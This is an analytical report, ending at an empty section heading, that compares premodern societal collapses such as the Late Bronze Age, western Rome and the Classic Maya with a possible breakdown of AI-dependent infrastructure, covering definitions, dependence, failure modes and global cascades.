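# Premodern Collapses and the Breakdown of an AI-Dependent World: Where the Comparison Fails

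## What collapse and AI dependence mean

Societal collapse is the large and lasting loss of a society's political and economic organisation. Historians and archaeologists use the term for events as different as the end of Roman rule in western Europe, the abandonment of Classic Maya cities in Central America and the destruction of the palace states of Bronze Age Greece. Writers since the eighteenth century have read the fall of Rome as a warning to their own societies, and more recent authors have given similar warnings about nuclear war, exhausted resources and climate change. If power companies, banks and hospitals come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI), a widespread AI failure could stop services that people need to live, and earlier collapses are an obvious place to look for guidance.

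F. U. Jehn, who writes Existential Crunch, a running review of collapse research, observes that scholars disagree about how to define collapse but keep returning to the same list of cases.

### Rival definitions of collapse

Researchers most often cite the definition of collapse given by the archaeologist Tainter (1988) in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, institutions and links that a society depends on. A kingdom with tax collectors, scribes, potters and long-distance traders is more complex than a village where every household does much the same work.

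Tainter's definition of collapse requires an established level of complexity, meaning that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. The Carolingian Empire of early medieval Europe broke up too soon to qualify, so he counts it as an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building. The loss of complexity must also be rapid, taking no more than a few decades, and must remove a substantial part of the political structure. He calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline.

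Signs of collapse in this sense include fewer social ranks, less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government. Complexity is a matter of degree, so small societies can collapse as well as empires, for example when settled farmers go back to foraging. Famine and depopulation may accompany collapse, but Tainter's definition does not require them. Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005), however, counts a drastic fall in population as a collapse in its own right. In *Introducing Collapse*, Middleton (2017) describes this view as almost the opposite of Tainter's political one.

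*A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), by a group led by philosophers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), rejects complexity as the measure of collapse. It starts from the analogy of a collapsed house, which can no longer shelter anyone, is damaged throughout and has to be rebuilt. Similarly, a society collapses when it loses the capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, such as food, shelter and security, and cannot easily get that capacity back. A three-day power cut after a storm does not count, because it is soon over. The fall of a government does not count either, so long as other organisations keep people supplied. Under this definition, collapse does not have to be fast, but it does depend on population size. A farming system that used to feed a million people and can now feed only a hundred thousand has collapsed,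 even though it could still feed a smaller society.

The main argument against Tainter in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) is that a loss of complexity can do a society good. Steel and colleagues give the example of an empire that splits into independent states, all of which function. Complexity has fallen, but most people would hesitate to say that society has collapsed. The seventh-century Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman state, is a harder case for Tainter. He later wrote that Byzantium revived because it cut back its government and let its economy reorganise around self-sufficient manors. Steel and colleagues reply that these changes look like a collapse by his 1988 definition. Tainter could answer that Byzantium simplified without dropping a whole level of complexity, but he never explains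 what a level is.

Under the needs-based definition, it will often be impossible to tell whether an ancient society collapsed, because the diet and safety of ordinary households are much harder to recover than palaces and inscriptions, which leave remains that archaeologists can date. Middleton raises a related doubt about another definition based on human welfare. Slave miners in the Roman world lived in conditions that most people would call intolerable, yet Rome was not collapsing at the time. Steel and colleagues can answer this objection because they judge what a society is able to provide, not what its rulers choose to provide. However, that ability is even harder to infer from ruins than actual living conditions are.

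In this report, collapse means a large and lasting loss of political and economic organisation, with or without mass death. For a comparison across three thousand years, it is simplest to ask separately whether people went hungry in each case. This definition is close to Tainter's but drops his requirement that the loss take no more than a few decades, which some of the best-known cases may not meet.

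### Three premodern cases

In the thirteenth century BC, trade and political alliances linked kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. The Hittites ruled most of Anatolia (modern Turkey) and Syria, Egypt was the other great power, and the Mycenaeans of Greece lived in smaller states, each centred on a fortified palace. *Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline 2024) places the end of this way of life shortly after 1200 BC, at a slightly different time in each region. The Hittite and Mycenaean political systems disappeared completely. In Greece, writing went out of use, and by Tainter's count the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. Those figures date from 1988 and are more reliable for the direction of change than for its exact size. Other societies survived. Assyria and Babylonia did well at first, but drought, famine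 and plague eventually reached them too, and the Assyrians then needed two centuries to recover, according to The Past's *After 1177 BC*, an article on Cline's book of that name. The Phoenicians, on the coast of the Levant, won control of the Mediterranean trade routes, and the Cypriots exported iron goods.

The Roman Empire divided permanently into western and eastern halves in AD 395. Over the following decades the western government lost province after province to Visigoths, Vandals and other groups, and in 476 the military commander Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to rule from Italy. Some historians date the end to 480, when assassins killed Julius Nepos, the last western emperor with a legitimate title. Several kingdoms replaced the western state, but much of Roman life continued in them. World History Encyclopedia's *Map of the Fall of the Western Roman Empire,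 c. 480 CE* records that Latin remained the language of administration and that Roman law and coinage persisted. Middleton therefore distinguishes the western political system, which collapsed in the fifth century, from Roman civilisation, which changed without collapsing. The eastern empire survived, and ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), the first part of a blog essay on the fall of the empire, stresses that nothing comparable to the western collapse happened there at any time near the fifth century.

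The Classic Maya lived in many competing kingdoms, rather than a single state, in the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Each kingdom centred on a "holy lord" who combined religious, military and political power. Between about AD 750 and 1050, nearly all of these lowland city-states emptied or became much smaller and simpler, and the royal monuments, palace art and inscriptions that had served the holy lords disappeared. *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén* (Demarest 2013) shows that the pace varied widely. In the southwestern Petén, a region of northern Guatemala, people began to leave some villages as early as 700 to 730, and by 800 many of the cities there were empty or held only a few clusters of huts. Ceibal, in the same region, lasted into the tenth century. Maya culture continued elsewhere throughout, and the northern lowlands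 recovered significantly.

Whether the Maya collapsed depends more on the choice of definition than it does for Rome or the Bronze Age states. By Tainter's definition, the southwestern Petén clearly collapsed, since it lost its whole political order within a few generations at most. The lowlands as a whole are a less clear case, because the process there took three centuries, far longer than a few decades. A strict reader might call the whole episode a decline, though Tainter himself uses the Maya as one of his three main examples of collapse. The needs-based definition raises a different question. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, point out that both sides in the Maya debate accept that the divine kings lost their position, and they focus instead on why the population of the cities fell. In their view, Maya society collapsed if people died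 of hunger, disease and war, but if people mostly left for places with better prospects, they adapted and the collapse was limited to their rulers.

The evidence allows for both explanations of the missing population. *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* describes severe environmental stress and growing conflict, but also trade shifting from overland routes to the sea and people choosing to move elsewhere. Under the definition adopted above, the lowland kingdoms collapsed whichever explanation accounts for more of the loss.

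### Using AI and depending on it

AI dependence means that a function people need, such as supplying a city with water, clearing a payment or getting medicines to a pharmacy, cannot be kept at the needed level without AI systems. An AI system is software that has learned patterns from data and uses them to predict, classify, write or act.

Dependence on AI comes in degrees. At the lowest, AI is a convenience, and people who lose it go back to an older method. Further along, the function survives the loss of AI but becomes more expensive, slower or less well done. At the far end, nobody can replace the AI before people suffer serious harm. Whether a function has reached that point depends on how long its buffer lasts and on its substitution time. A buffer is any stock or spare capacity that keeps the function going after its supply stops, and the substitution time is the time needed to get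 a replacement working. Suppose a pharmacy chain holds ten days of medicines and relies on an AI system to order more. If staff can restore ordering by telephone in two days, losing the system is a nuisance. If they need a month because nobody remembers which supplier makes what, patients go without medicine for about twenty days.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of British and European financial regulation, Shelby (2026) offers a similar scale for a single firm. Shelby calls a dependency substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced version or a method without AI, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. A separate rating records how critical the service is, so that the firm does not spend effort protecting something it could do without.

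This scale suits a firm that fears losing one supplier, but it needs adjusting for a whole society. A service that can switch between several AI models but has no other way to operate would still stop if all the models failed together. Shelby would class that service as substitutable, although it is fully dependent on AI by the definition given here.

Adoption figures measure how many organisations use AI, not how many could carry on without it. Finance, the sector that runs payments, is an example. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the country's financial regulators, published their third survey of AI in financial services in November 2024. As Shelby reports, about three quarters of firms were already using AI and another tenth expected to start within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products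 run, accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. These figures were two years old by late 2026, and use has probably grown since.

Two of Shelby's invented but realistic examples show the difference between using AI and depending on it. One firm gives its first-line customer queries to an AI assistant but keeps a staffed call centre that could handle the volume, so it could manage without AI despite using it heavily. Another firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with an AI model, then scraps the rules, so it can no longer go back to them. Both firms would give the same answer to a survey that asked whether they used AI.

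Power, water, logistics, health care and software need the same test, and counting adopters would not show where any of them falls on the scale. For an electricity grid, the test is whether engineers could still balance supply and demand without an AI forecast, and for a water company, whether staff could run pumps and dosing by hand. A haulier would need people who can plan routes and loads, and a hospital would need clinicians who can read scans as fast as patients arrive. Software is slightly different because code written by an AI system keeps running after the system is switched off. Dependence would appear later, when something broke and the remaining programmers had to understand and repair the code.

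Dependence on digital systems is older and more widespread than dependence on AI. *When digital systems fail*, a 2026 expert report from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and partner organisations, describes digital infrastructure as central to health care, finance and emergency response. A hospital with only electronic records may be unable to function without its network even if it does not need AI.

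### Four kinds of breakdown

A breakdown is a failure of AI systems that is widespread and lasting enough to stop functions people need. It can happen in four ways, which differ in how quickly anyone would notice the failure and what would fix it.

The most obvious kind of breakdown is an outage or a withdrawal of service. AI models run in data centres that need electricity, cooling and network connections, and most users reach them over the internet. The same UNDRR report considers it plausible that a large failure could spread through critical digital systems, which it calls a "digital pandemic". UN Ukraine's *Digital risks* (2026), a press release about the report, lists solar storms, cuts to submarine cables, satellite disruptions and extreme weather as possible triggers. A withdrawal has the same effect without physical damage, for instance when a supplier goes bankrupt or a government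 orders the supplier to stop serving a country. In either case, users know at once that the service has gone.

A flaw that many systems share may go unnoticed for much longer. When several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or defect, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Shelby is particularly concerned that AI can fail while appearing to work. A model that approves loans may become steadily less accurate as a bank takes on a new kind of customer, but it will still process every application on time. If many firms build on the same few foundation models, one such error could appear at all of them at once, and no single firm could see how widely it had spread. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified this concentration of suppliers as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system.

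Attack differs from both because somebody intends the harm and can choose when it happens. Attackers may disable the AI service or feed it text or data that causes it to act against its users. They can also use AI themselves. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British finance ministry warned that the most advanced models were already more capable than a skilled human practitioner in cyber operations, as well as faster and cheaper.

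The last kind is people gradually losing the ability to work without AI. This does not interrupt a service by itself, and for years it may look like a saving. Staff who know how to do the work retire or move to other jobs, and their successors never learn it. Shelby argues that a human fallback protects a service only if the people are in post, still know how to do the job and practise it often enough. If a firm has let those conditions lapse when an outage, a flaw or an attack occurs, it cannot recover in time from a loss that would once have been merely expensive.

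No society has yet collapsed because AI systems failed, so all the evidence about such a collapse is indirect. It comes from software outages, which have been short so far, from firms' tests of their fallbacks, and from premodern societies that collapsed. A breakdown would become a collapse only if the institutions that had relied on AI stayed broken, whether because the AI did not come back or because too much else had failed in the meantime. If payments or deliveries stopped for a week and then resumed, people might die, but the episode would fall outside both Tainter's definition and the UBC group's.

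## Stating a historical lesson so that it can be tested

Lessons from past collapses are usually short, general claims like "drought brings down states". Such a claim leaves out how the harm came about, so nobody can check whether it applies to a society that depends on AI. The first step is to restate the lesson as a mechanism, the chain of causes that produced the outcome, and to list the conditions that chain needs.

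In one possible causal chain, drought leads to poor harvests, which reduce tax revenue until the ruler cannot pay soldiers. This requires a government that depends mainly on taxes from local crops and has too little stored grain to cover the bad years. A modern state that taxes wages and sales does not meet the first condition, so this version of the lesson does not apply to it. Drought could still harm such a state, for instance by depriving power stations of cooling water, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

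### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

Anyone who applies a Roman lesson to the present is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument: two cases are known to be alike in some ways, the first has a further feature, and so the second plausibly has it too. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out such arguments as a table, with one column for each case. The entries fall into three groups, whose names come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, the negative analogy of known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the first case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the second.

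Further research moves entries out of the neutral group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Niels Bohr's model of the atom as an example. The model worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more electrons, some of the neutral entries turned out to be differences.

Many likenesses between two cases have nothing to do with the conclusion, so counting likenesses and differences does not show whether an analogy is good. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known likenesses and the feature in question. She also ruled out any analogy in which the two cases were known to differ in an essential way. What counts as essential depends on the conclusion, and the philosopher Paul Bartha later improved on this second rule for that reason. For example, the difference between Roman clerks' papyrus and modern clerks' databases is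 irrelevant to whether a city without grain goes hungry, but it matters a great deal to a lesson about how officials kept collecting taxes during an invasion. Bartha's method is to spell out the connection in the first case and then look for a difference that would break it in the second. A difference that weakens or reverses a lesson in this way is called a disanalogy.

For AI dependence, the neutral group is large. Nobody knows, for example, how many water companies could still run their pumps and dosing by hand. A company can find out whether it could by switching off its AI system for a day under supervision, whereas many gaps in our knowledge of the fifth century will never be filled.

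### What a long record of survival shows

Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, and some writers on catastrophic risk conclude that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes are unlikely to end it now. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, examines the reasoning behind this view. One formula for the yearly probability of an event that has never happened is

P = 1/(3n),

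where n is the number of years that have passed without it. With n = 200,000, the probability of extinction is about two in a million per year, or 0.2 per cent per thousand years. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 77 years when Baum wrote, so the same formula gives about four in a thousand per year.

The formula assumes that the risk has stayed the same throughout the record. Baum objects that only one of the three parts of risk, the hazard, is likely to have stayed roughly constant. The hazard is the source of danger, the exposure is the population subject to it, and the vulnerability is how much harm that population would suffer. Asteroids, for example, have probably struck the Earth at much the same rate throughout human history, but the societies they might strike have changed greatly.

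Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A large one disrupted telegraph systems in 1859. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. At those rates, humanity has lived through at least several hundred of them, nearly all without harm, because there was no electrical equipment to damage. A similar storm today could disrupt power networks, pipelines, satellites and railways. Estimates of the cost vary widely, and some are in the trillions of dollars. Humanity's long record of surviving these storms is therefore almost no evidence of how well an electrified society would cope.

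Baum gives the record some weight. Early humans survived one or two ice-age cycles and several very large eruptions, so there is probably no frequent natural hazard that nobody could survive. Some risks may have fallen, since people are now more numerous, more widely spread and better equipped.

Baum's paper covers natural hazards. Solar storms, for example, are an old hazard to which people have become newly vulnerable, whereas the failure of an AI system is a new hazard, so past collapses cannot show how often it will happen. They can help only with vulnerability, by showing what happens to people when a service they rely on stops, whatever the cause. Three of the four kinds of breakdown described earlier (outages, shared flaws and attacks) are hazards. The fourth, the gradual loss of human skills, belongs mainly under vulnerability because it lengthens the time needed to restore a service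 by other means.

### How far back a comparison can reach

Jehn accepts Baum's objection to using the whole of human history, but he argues that societies of roughly the last 2,000 years are similar enough to ours to be informative. His main evidence comes from Seshat, a large historical and archaeological database.

He relies on a 2018 study by Turchin, Currie and colleagues, *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They collected data on 414 societies from 30 places around the world, going back to the beginnings of farming. From 51 variables they built nine measures of complexity: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, specialised government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of literature, and money.

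They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted sum of the nine scores that captures the most variation between societies. If the scores were unrelated, this sum would capture only about a ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent. It captured about 77 per cent (Jehn gives 76), and all nine measures contributed about equally. Societies with large populations also tended to have officials, roads, writing and coins. The pattern also held when the researchers predicted one region's scores from the rest of the world, although the predictions were much better for North America than for Southeast Asia.

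Jehn finds that in most regions this combined score climbed for one or two thousand years and then stayed fairly level. Most of the societies had reached the high level by about the first century AD, though Upper Egypt got there some 5,000 years ago and the societies of Oceania never did. He concludes that a society that has reached this plateau is a reasonable stand-in for a modern one.

The main weakness of this argument is that the data stop just before the industrial revolution. Jehn has to assume that a modern society would score about as high as the most complex premodern ones, and he admits this is a big assumption. Even if it were correct, none of the nine measures in the score records how many households grow their own food or how long a city's stores would last, so two societies with identical scores could suffer very differently when deliveries stop.

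The database also tracks growth better than collapse. Turchin and colleagues took one reading per century and left out states that rose and fell between readings. When a state collapsed and a large neighbour immediately took over its land, the score hardly changed. They say that explaining collapse would need additional data and different methods.

Jehn is more convincing when he relies on human behaviour, which has changed less than technology. He expects lessons to carry over about coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each person is tempted to hold back. These lessons apply wherever people have partly conflicting interests, as they do in every society. He also notes that past societies tended to fare better when they came close to meeting current United Nations goals, such as ending hunger and protecting land from degradation.

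A list of conditions for each lesson is therefore more useful than a single cut-off date. A lesson about cooperation from a farming village 5,000 years ago might hold, while a lesson about food supply from a kingdom of 1700 might fail because most of its people still farmed.

### How a biased record spoils a lesson

Historians also have to establish that the events behind a lesson happened as described. According to an Aeon essay on the end of civilisations, officials and aristocrats did most of the writing before the printing press, and ordinary people left few lasting traces. The surviving accounts therefore tend to describe how collapse affected elites.

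A famous Egyptian text shows the problem. Ankhtifi was a provincial governor in southern Egypt during the First Intermediate Period (about 2160 to 2055 BC), when royal power had broken up and local rulers had gained more freedom. According to the account of his life, "the whole of Upper Egypt died of hunger" and people ate their own children. A reader could easily conclude that mass starvation follows when central government fails.

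Ankhtifi had good reasons to exaggerate. In *'I Am the Champion Who Has No Peer!'*, Hammer writes that Egyptian officials used tomb texts to impress the gods and the living, partly so that people would keep making the offerings that sustained the dead man's soul. Ankhtifi repeatedly calls himself a champion without equal, and Hammer thinks he probably exaggerated the disorder he found in a district he took over. The kings who later reunited Egypt also had reason to portray the preceding period as chaotic. According to the Aeon essay, ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common during that period, and there is little convincing evidence of mass starvation.

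A motive to exaggerate does not prove there was no famine, and Egyptologists still disagree. Demidchik's *'I Gave Grain to All of Dendera in Its Entirety'* describes the two main positions. The older view is that low Nile floods, perhaps combined with the breakdown of state food distribution, caused a series of disastrous famines. Juan Carlos Moreno García argued in the 1990s that famines were no worse than at other times, and that local governors used the theme to justify their power.

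Demidchik tests this second explanation on inscriptions from the town of Dendera, where at least three men boasted of feeding large numbers of people. None appears to have been a governor or even a senior official, but all had unusually expensive funerary monuments. Demidchik concludes that they advertised their generosity mainly to show that they deserved such monuments. In *Years of Hunger*, Demidchik treats the famines as real and credits the recovery to a better environment, restored order and state support for farming.

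Food shortages in some parts of Egypt therefore seem likely, but we cannot tell from Ankhtifi's text how many people died or whether political breakdown was the cause. Using this period as a warning about failed government requires evidence from other sources.

In other cases, the collapse itself is in dispute. Diamond argues that the society of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) committed "ecocide", destroying itself by ruining its environment. The Aeon essay argues instead that the islanders lived sustainably until the nineteenth century, when colonialism and disease devastated them, and that only 111 were left by 1877. If so, the island is evidence about the danger of contact with a more powerful outside society. It would no longer be evidence about the danger of exhausting resources, though other societies may still have exhausted theirs.

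Large databases still have this problem. In the Seshat study, Turchin and colleagues could not find values for about 3,700 of roughly 21,000 data points. Dropping every incomplete entry would have removed almost half the data and left only one entry for Australia and Oceania. The researchers instead filled the gaps with plausible values, repeated the analysis many times with different values, and found that their main result held. Filling gaps this way represents little-studied societies more fairly, but it cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

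### Separating industry from AI

The second step is to sort the differences between past and present by when they arose. Some came with industry and large cities, and others come from AI. One test is to picture a large city in 1990, which had electricity, supermarkets and computers but did not depend on AI. If that city already differed from the ancient world in some way, AI did not create that difference.

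By this test, much of today's fragility comes from industrialisation. In July 1977 New York lost nearly all its electricity. Arson and looting followed, 550 police officers were injured, and police arrested 4,500 looters. The Aeon essay notes that most New Yorkers would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. The city's financial troubles also contributed to the disorder, but AI had no part in it. Farms that need manufactured fertiliser and factories that keep only a few weeks' worth of critical parts are fragile for industrial reasons too. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, stocks of hard drives ran out quickly and factories closed on several continents.

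AI adds a smaller set of differences: flaws that spread through shared models, errors that go unnoticed because the service keeps running, and the gradual loss of human skills. The last of these extends an older trend, since industry had already divided practical knowledge among specialists. Few people today could explain how a zip works, but somebody still knows how to make one. Where people have handed a task entirely to AI, there may eventually be nobody who can do it.

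Sorting the differences into those shared by all industrial societies and those specific to AI shows where to look for evidence. Industrial societies have experienced blackouts, strikes, floods and wartime shortages for more than a century, and these cases are often a better guide to modern cities than Rome is. There is much less evidence on the AI-specific differences, and most of it comes from recent outages and company tests.

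The cause of a food shortage affects which remedies make sense. Training staff to order food by telephone would help if an AI ordering system failed, but it would do nothing for a city whose roads and ports had closed. Larger food stocks would help in both cases.

Some differences belong in both groups. Shops kept small stocks before they used AI, but better forecasts may lead them to keep even less. AI would then have worsened an older weakness, and it would be useful to measure how much smaller the stocks have become.

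### A worked example: trade and specialised regions

One common lesson is that specialised regions suffer most when long-distance trade fails. For example, a district that grows olives for export and buys its grain, tools and pottery from elsewhere loses both its income and its supplies when trade stops. It has to clear land for grain and find people who can make tools and pots, and its inhabitants go without these goods until they succeed. A neighbouring district that always produced most of these things for itself has much less to change.

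The lesson applies only to a region that depends on distant suppliers and cannot replace them in time. The interruption must also outlast local stocks, and local production must be slow to start.

The end of Roman rule in the west broadly fits this pattern. Regions that had belonged to the empire for centuries had come to depend on a large, connected market of specialised producers. When that market disappeared, many had to change what they produced and how they produced it. The regions that had been in the empire longest were among the worst affected, which supports the mechanism because they had had the most time to specialise. The evidence is rough, since it describes whole regions and does not measure how much individual households lost.

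The Late Bronze Age collapse offers some further support. The kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean relied on one another for food and for tin, which smiths needed to make bronze. Losing this trade helped bring down most of the kingdoms, although drought and war did damage at the same time.

The table compares the conditions in the Roman west with those in a modern city or industrial region.

| Condition | Roman west | Today | Source of the difference |
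|---|---|---|---|
| Essentials come from far away | Often true of tools and household goods; most families still grew food | True of food, fuel, medicine and spare parts | Industry and cities |
| No other supplier can step in | True once the wider market had gone | Depends on the product and on how far the failure spreads | Mostly industry; AI where many firms share a model |
| Stocks run out before trade resumes | True, because the old market did not return in time | Likely in a long interruption, since many firms hold little stock | Industry; AI may reduce stocks further |
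| Local production is slow to start | Farmers and craftsmen had to change what they made | Many products need factories, machines and imported materials | Industry; AI where people have lost the skills |

The lesson applies more strongly today because nearly all of these conditions hold to a greater degree. The main exception is the second. Roman merchants also shipped grain and oil between continents, but modern buyers can choose among suppliers all over the world, so a local failure may be easier to survive now, provided the alternative suppliers don't fail too.

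The lesson also needs rewording, because the specialised region may no longer be the one that suffers most. When the Thai factories flooded, manufacturers on other continents had to close because they could not get hard drives. Baum cites research on places where a volcanic eruption could do disproportionate damage to the world economy, including Taiwan, a major producer of computer chips, and the Strait of Malacca, a busy shipping route. A better modern version of the lesson is that people suffer most when they depend on a distant specialist whom they cannot replace before their stocks run out.

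Almost all of this would be true without AI. AI matters to the lesson in two ways, and both depend on facts that nobody has yet established for most industries. First, AI may help run the trade by forecasting demand, planning routes or checking payments, so its failure could stop goods from moving even if the farms, ships and roads were undamaged. Second, AI is becoming a specialised import, since many organisations buy it from a few companies that run their models in distant data centres. A city cannot stockpile the answers it will need from an AI service next month as it can stockpile grain. Before the service stopped, it would need to have its own copy of a model and the computers to run it, or staff who could do the work themselves.

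## Comparing extent: regional collapse and global failure

A city that loses its AI systems will recover sooner if people elsewhere still have working ones and can help. Premodern collapses always left other regions that could give such help. Assyria did well for a time after the Mycenaean palaces burned, and the eastern Roman Empire went on collecting taxes while the western half fell apart. A failure that reached every region at once would remove that source of help, so the extent of a collapse affects how severe it is as well as how many people it reaches.

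### What outside societies did

An outside society is one that escapes the collapse and can shelter, conquer, trade with or teach the survivors. Neighbours of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms did all of these things, usually for their own benefit. Ramesses III of Egypt, who fought off several groups of migrants early in the twelfth century BC, claimed to have settled his captives in Egyptian strongholds. Other migrants settled on the coast of the southern Levant, where people in the Philistine towns made Aegean-style pottery. DNA from burials in Ashkelon, one of these towns, shows that people from southern Europe arrived at about that time.

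Outside societies also kept skills alive. The script of the Mycenaean palaces died out, and nobody could read it again until 1952. But Greek speakers on Cyprus took up a local script, and in about the eighth century BC the mainland Greeks made a new alphabet from the letters of the Phoenicians, who had survived the collapse. In Carchemish, a city in northern Syria ruled by a branch of the Hittite royal family, people kept carving inscriptions in one of the old Hittite scripts for centuries after the Hittite capital emptied.

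This help was slow and unreliable. Mainland Greece went without writing for roughly four hundred years, and even Assyria and Babylonia escaped the collapse only at first.

The eastern Roman Empire was richer and better organised than any neighbour the Mycenaeans had, but it could not save the west. In 468 it sent a huge fleet to retake North Africa from the Vandals, who destroyed much of it with fire ships. The eastern emperor Justinian conquered North Africa in the 530s, two generations after the last western emperor. He then invaded Italy, where nearly twenty years of war probably did more damage than the Gothic kings had. Justinian's lawyers also collected Roman law into a single body of texts, and scholars in Italy began teaching from it again in the late eleventh century.

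A collapse does less damage when a functioning neighbour has resources to spare, can reach the survivors and stands to gain from helping or ruling them. Ships and aircraft make survivors much easier to reach today, but it is less certain that a functioning neighbour would exist.

### Tainter's argument that no state collapses alone

Tainter took this reasoning further in 1988. He argued that a weakened state can collapse only where no strong rival is close enough to take it over. Complex states now cover almost all inhabited land, so when one is failing, a neighbour absorbs it, a stronger power or an international lender props it up, or its own people bear whatever burden is needed to keep it going. In his view, no single country can collapse any more, and if collapse comes again, it will happen everywhere at once.

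Tainter's precedents are the Mycenaean and Maya kingdoms, each a group of rivals of roughly equal strength. A king who cut spending on soldiers and monuments invited conquest, so every kingdom kept spending, and those in each group exhausted themselves within a fairly short time of one another. He thought modern states were caught in the same kind of competition.

Somalia is a difficult case for Tainter. Its central government fell in January 1991, no neighbour absorbed it, and the country had no permanent national government again until 2012. A loss of political organisation that lasts two decades is a collapse by the definition adopted above. Tainter could answer that foreign troops, food aid and money sent home by emigrants stopped the loss from going further, which is probably true. Outside support therefore seems to limit collapses more reliably than it prevents them.

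The argument also assumes that the rescuer can still function. If one country's banks lose the AI systems that clear payments, a neighbour can lend money and staff, provided its own banks do not rely on the same systems.

### Widening and deepening

Regional crises could become global only once the world had become a single system, a change that Davies (2024), head of education at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, traces in *From Regions to the World*. He distinguishes widening, the spread of trade, money, migration and ideas over a larger area, from deepening, a rise in the share of all activity that depends on those links. He imagines a trading region in which 5 per cent of production and consumption passes through long-distance trade, and later 60 per cent does. The region is no larger, but a break in trade that once deprived the rich of luxuries would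 now deprive ordinary households of things they use every day.

Worldwide trade routes appeared long before most people depended on them. In the sixteenth century, Spanish ships sailing between Mexico and Manila completed a trade circuit around the globe, yet a hundred years later most production was still local. For this reason Davies does not count the seventeenth century as a global crisis, although revolts and political breakdowns occurred in Europe and China at the same time. The historian Geoffrey Parker does, citing the cooling climate the two regions shared. Davies agrees about the climate but sees several separate crises with a common trigger.

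Davies dates the first truly global crisis from 1914 to 1945. Railways, steamships and the telegraph had already linked markets, and the new international financial system had its first global panic in 1873. Two world wars and the Great Depression then broke that system down. Davies holds that the Depression hurt China, India and Africa more than the United States. No government could end the crisis alone, and those that tried to withdraw from world trade made it worse, partly by going to war over resources, as Japan did.

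The crisis of these years did not become a global collapse. Empires fell, but most countries kept a working government, and the United States emerged strong enough to help rebuild others. Even a global crisis may leave some regions in good enough condition to act as outside societies.

Davies concludes that a global collapse is less likely than regional collapses used to be, because a rich and inventive world can deal with more kinds of trouble and its healthier regions can restore the others. But he thinks it would be far worse, because no region would escape and deepening would carry the damage into everyday life. He adds that complexity and the pursuit of efficiency make collapse more likely, since they allow failures to spread and remove spare capacity. He says wars and financial panics have likewise become rarer and more destructive.

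A small yearly risk also adds up over time. Davies puts the annual chance of a natural pandemic as bad as the Black Death at about 0.3 per cent. If that figure stayed constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.997^100).

Davies has better grounds for calling a global collapse "far worse" than for calling it "less likely". The greater damage follows from deepening, which economists can measure. The claim of lower probability rests on about 150 years of a single world system, with one global crisis and no global collapse. That record is too short to show how rare a collapse would be. Baum's objection applies here too, because the world's vulnerability has changed during those 150 years.

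In Davies's terms, AI mainly adds deepening. The internet had already reached nearly every country, but AI dependence increases the number of everyday functions in each country that rely on the same few distant services.

### Common causes and cascades

Regions can fail together through a common cause, such as a shared supplier or flaw. They can also fail through a cascade, in which one system fails because it needs the output of another that has failed.

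Davies's history includes a clear case of crises that shared a cause but did not cascade from one state to the next. In the third century AD, Rome went through fifty years of civil war, the Han dynasty ended in China, and the Parthian and Kushan empires broke up in Iran, Central Asia and northern India. Epidemics and a changing climate seem to have affected all of them, but their economies were separate, so the fall of one did little to bring down the others. The Late Bronze Age collapse looks more like a cascade because the kingdoms relied on one another for tin and food, but several shocks also hit them at the same time.

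AI services that share a cloud provider, a chip or a model can fail together, either from a single fault or in a cascade. A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres, and one power fault or bad software update there can stop every AI service that runs on them. A cascade follows if the customers of a failed service all switch to a second one and overload it. Overload can also happen within a single company. OpenAI traced a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes to a changed setting that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

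A loss of chip supply would take effect more slowly. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips. If its factories closed, the machines already in data centres would keep running, and the shortage would appear as they wore out or as demand grew. But a defect in a widely used chip, or in the software that controls it, could cause failures at once.

Every product built on the same AI model inherits its tendency to make certain mistakes. A cascade begins when one system's mistake becomes another's input. For example, a forecast that underestimates demand leads an ordering system to buy too little food, and a delivery planner then sends half-empty lorries to the wrong depots. Each later system works as designed on the information it receives, so the original mistake may be hard to find.

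Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise expect failures to become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision processes. They also caution that every step from a local error to worldwide damage needs its own evidence.

### How a small shared risk changes the odds

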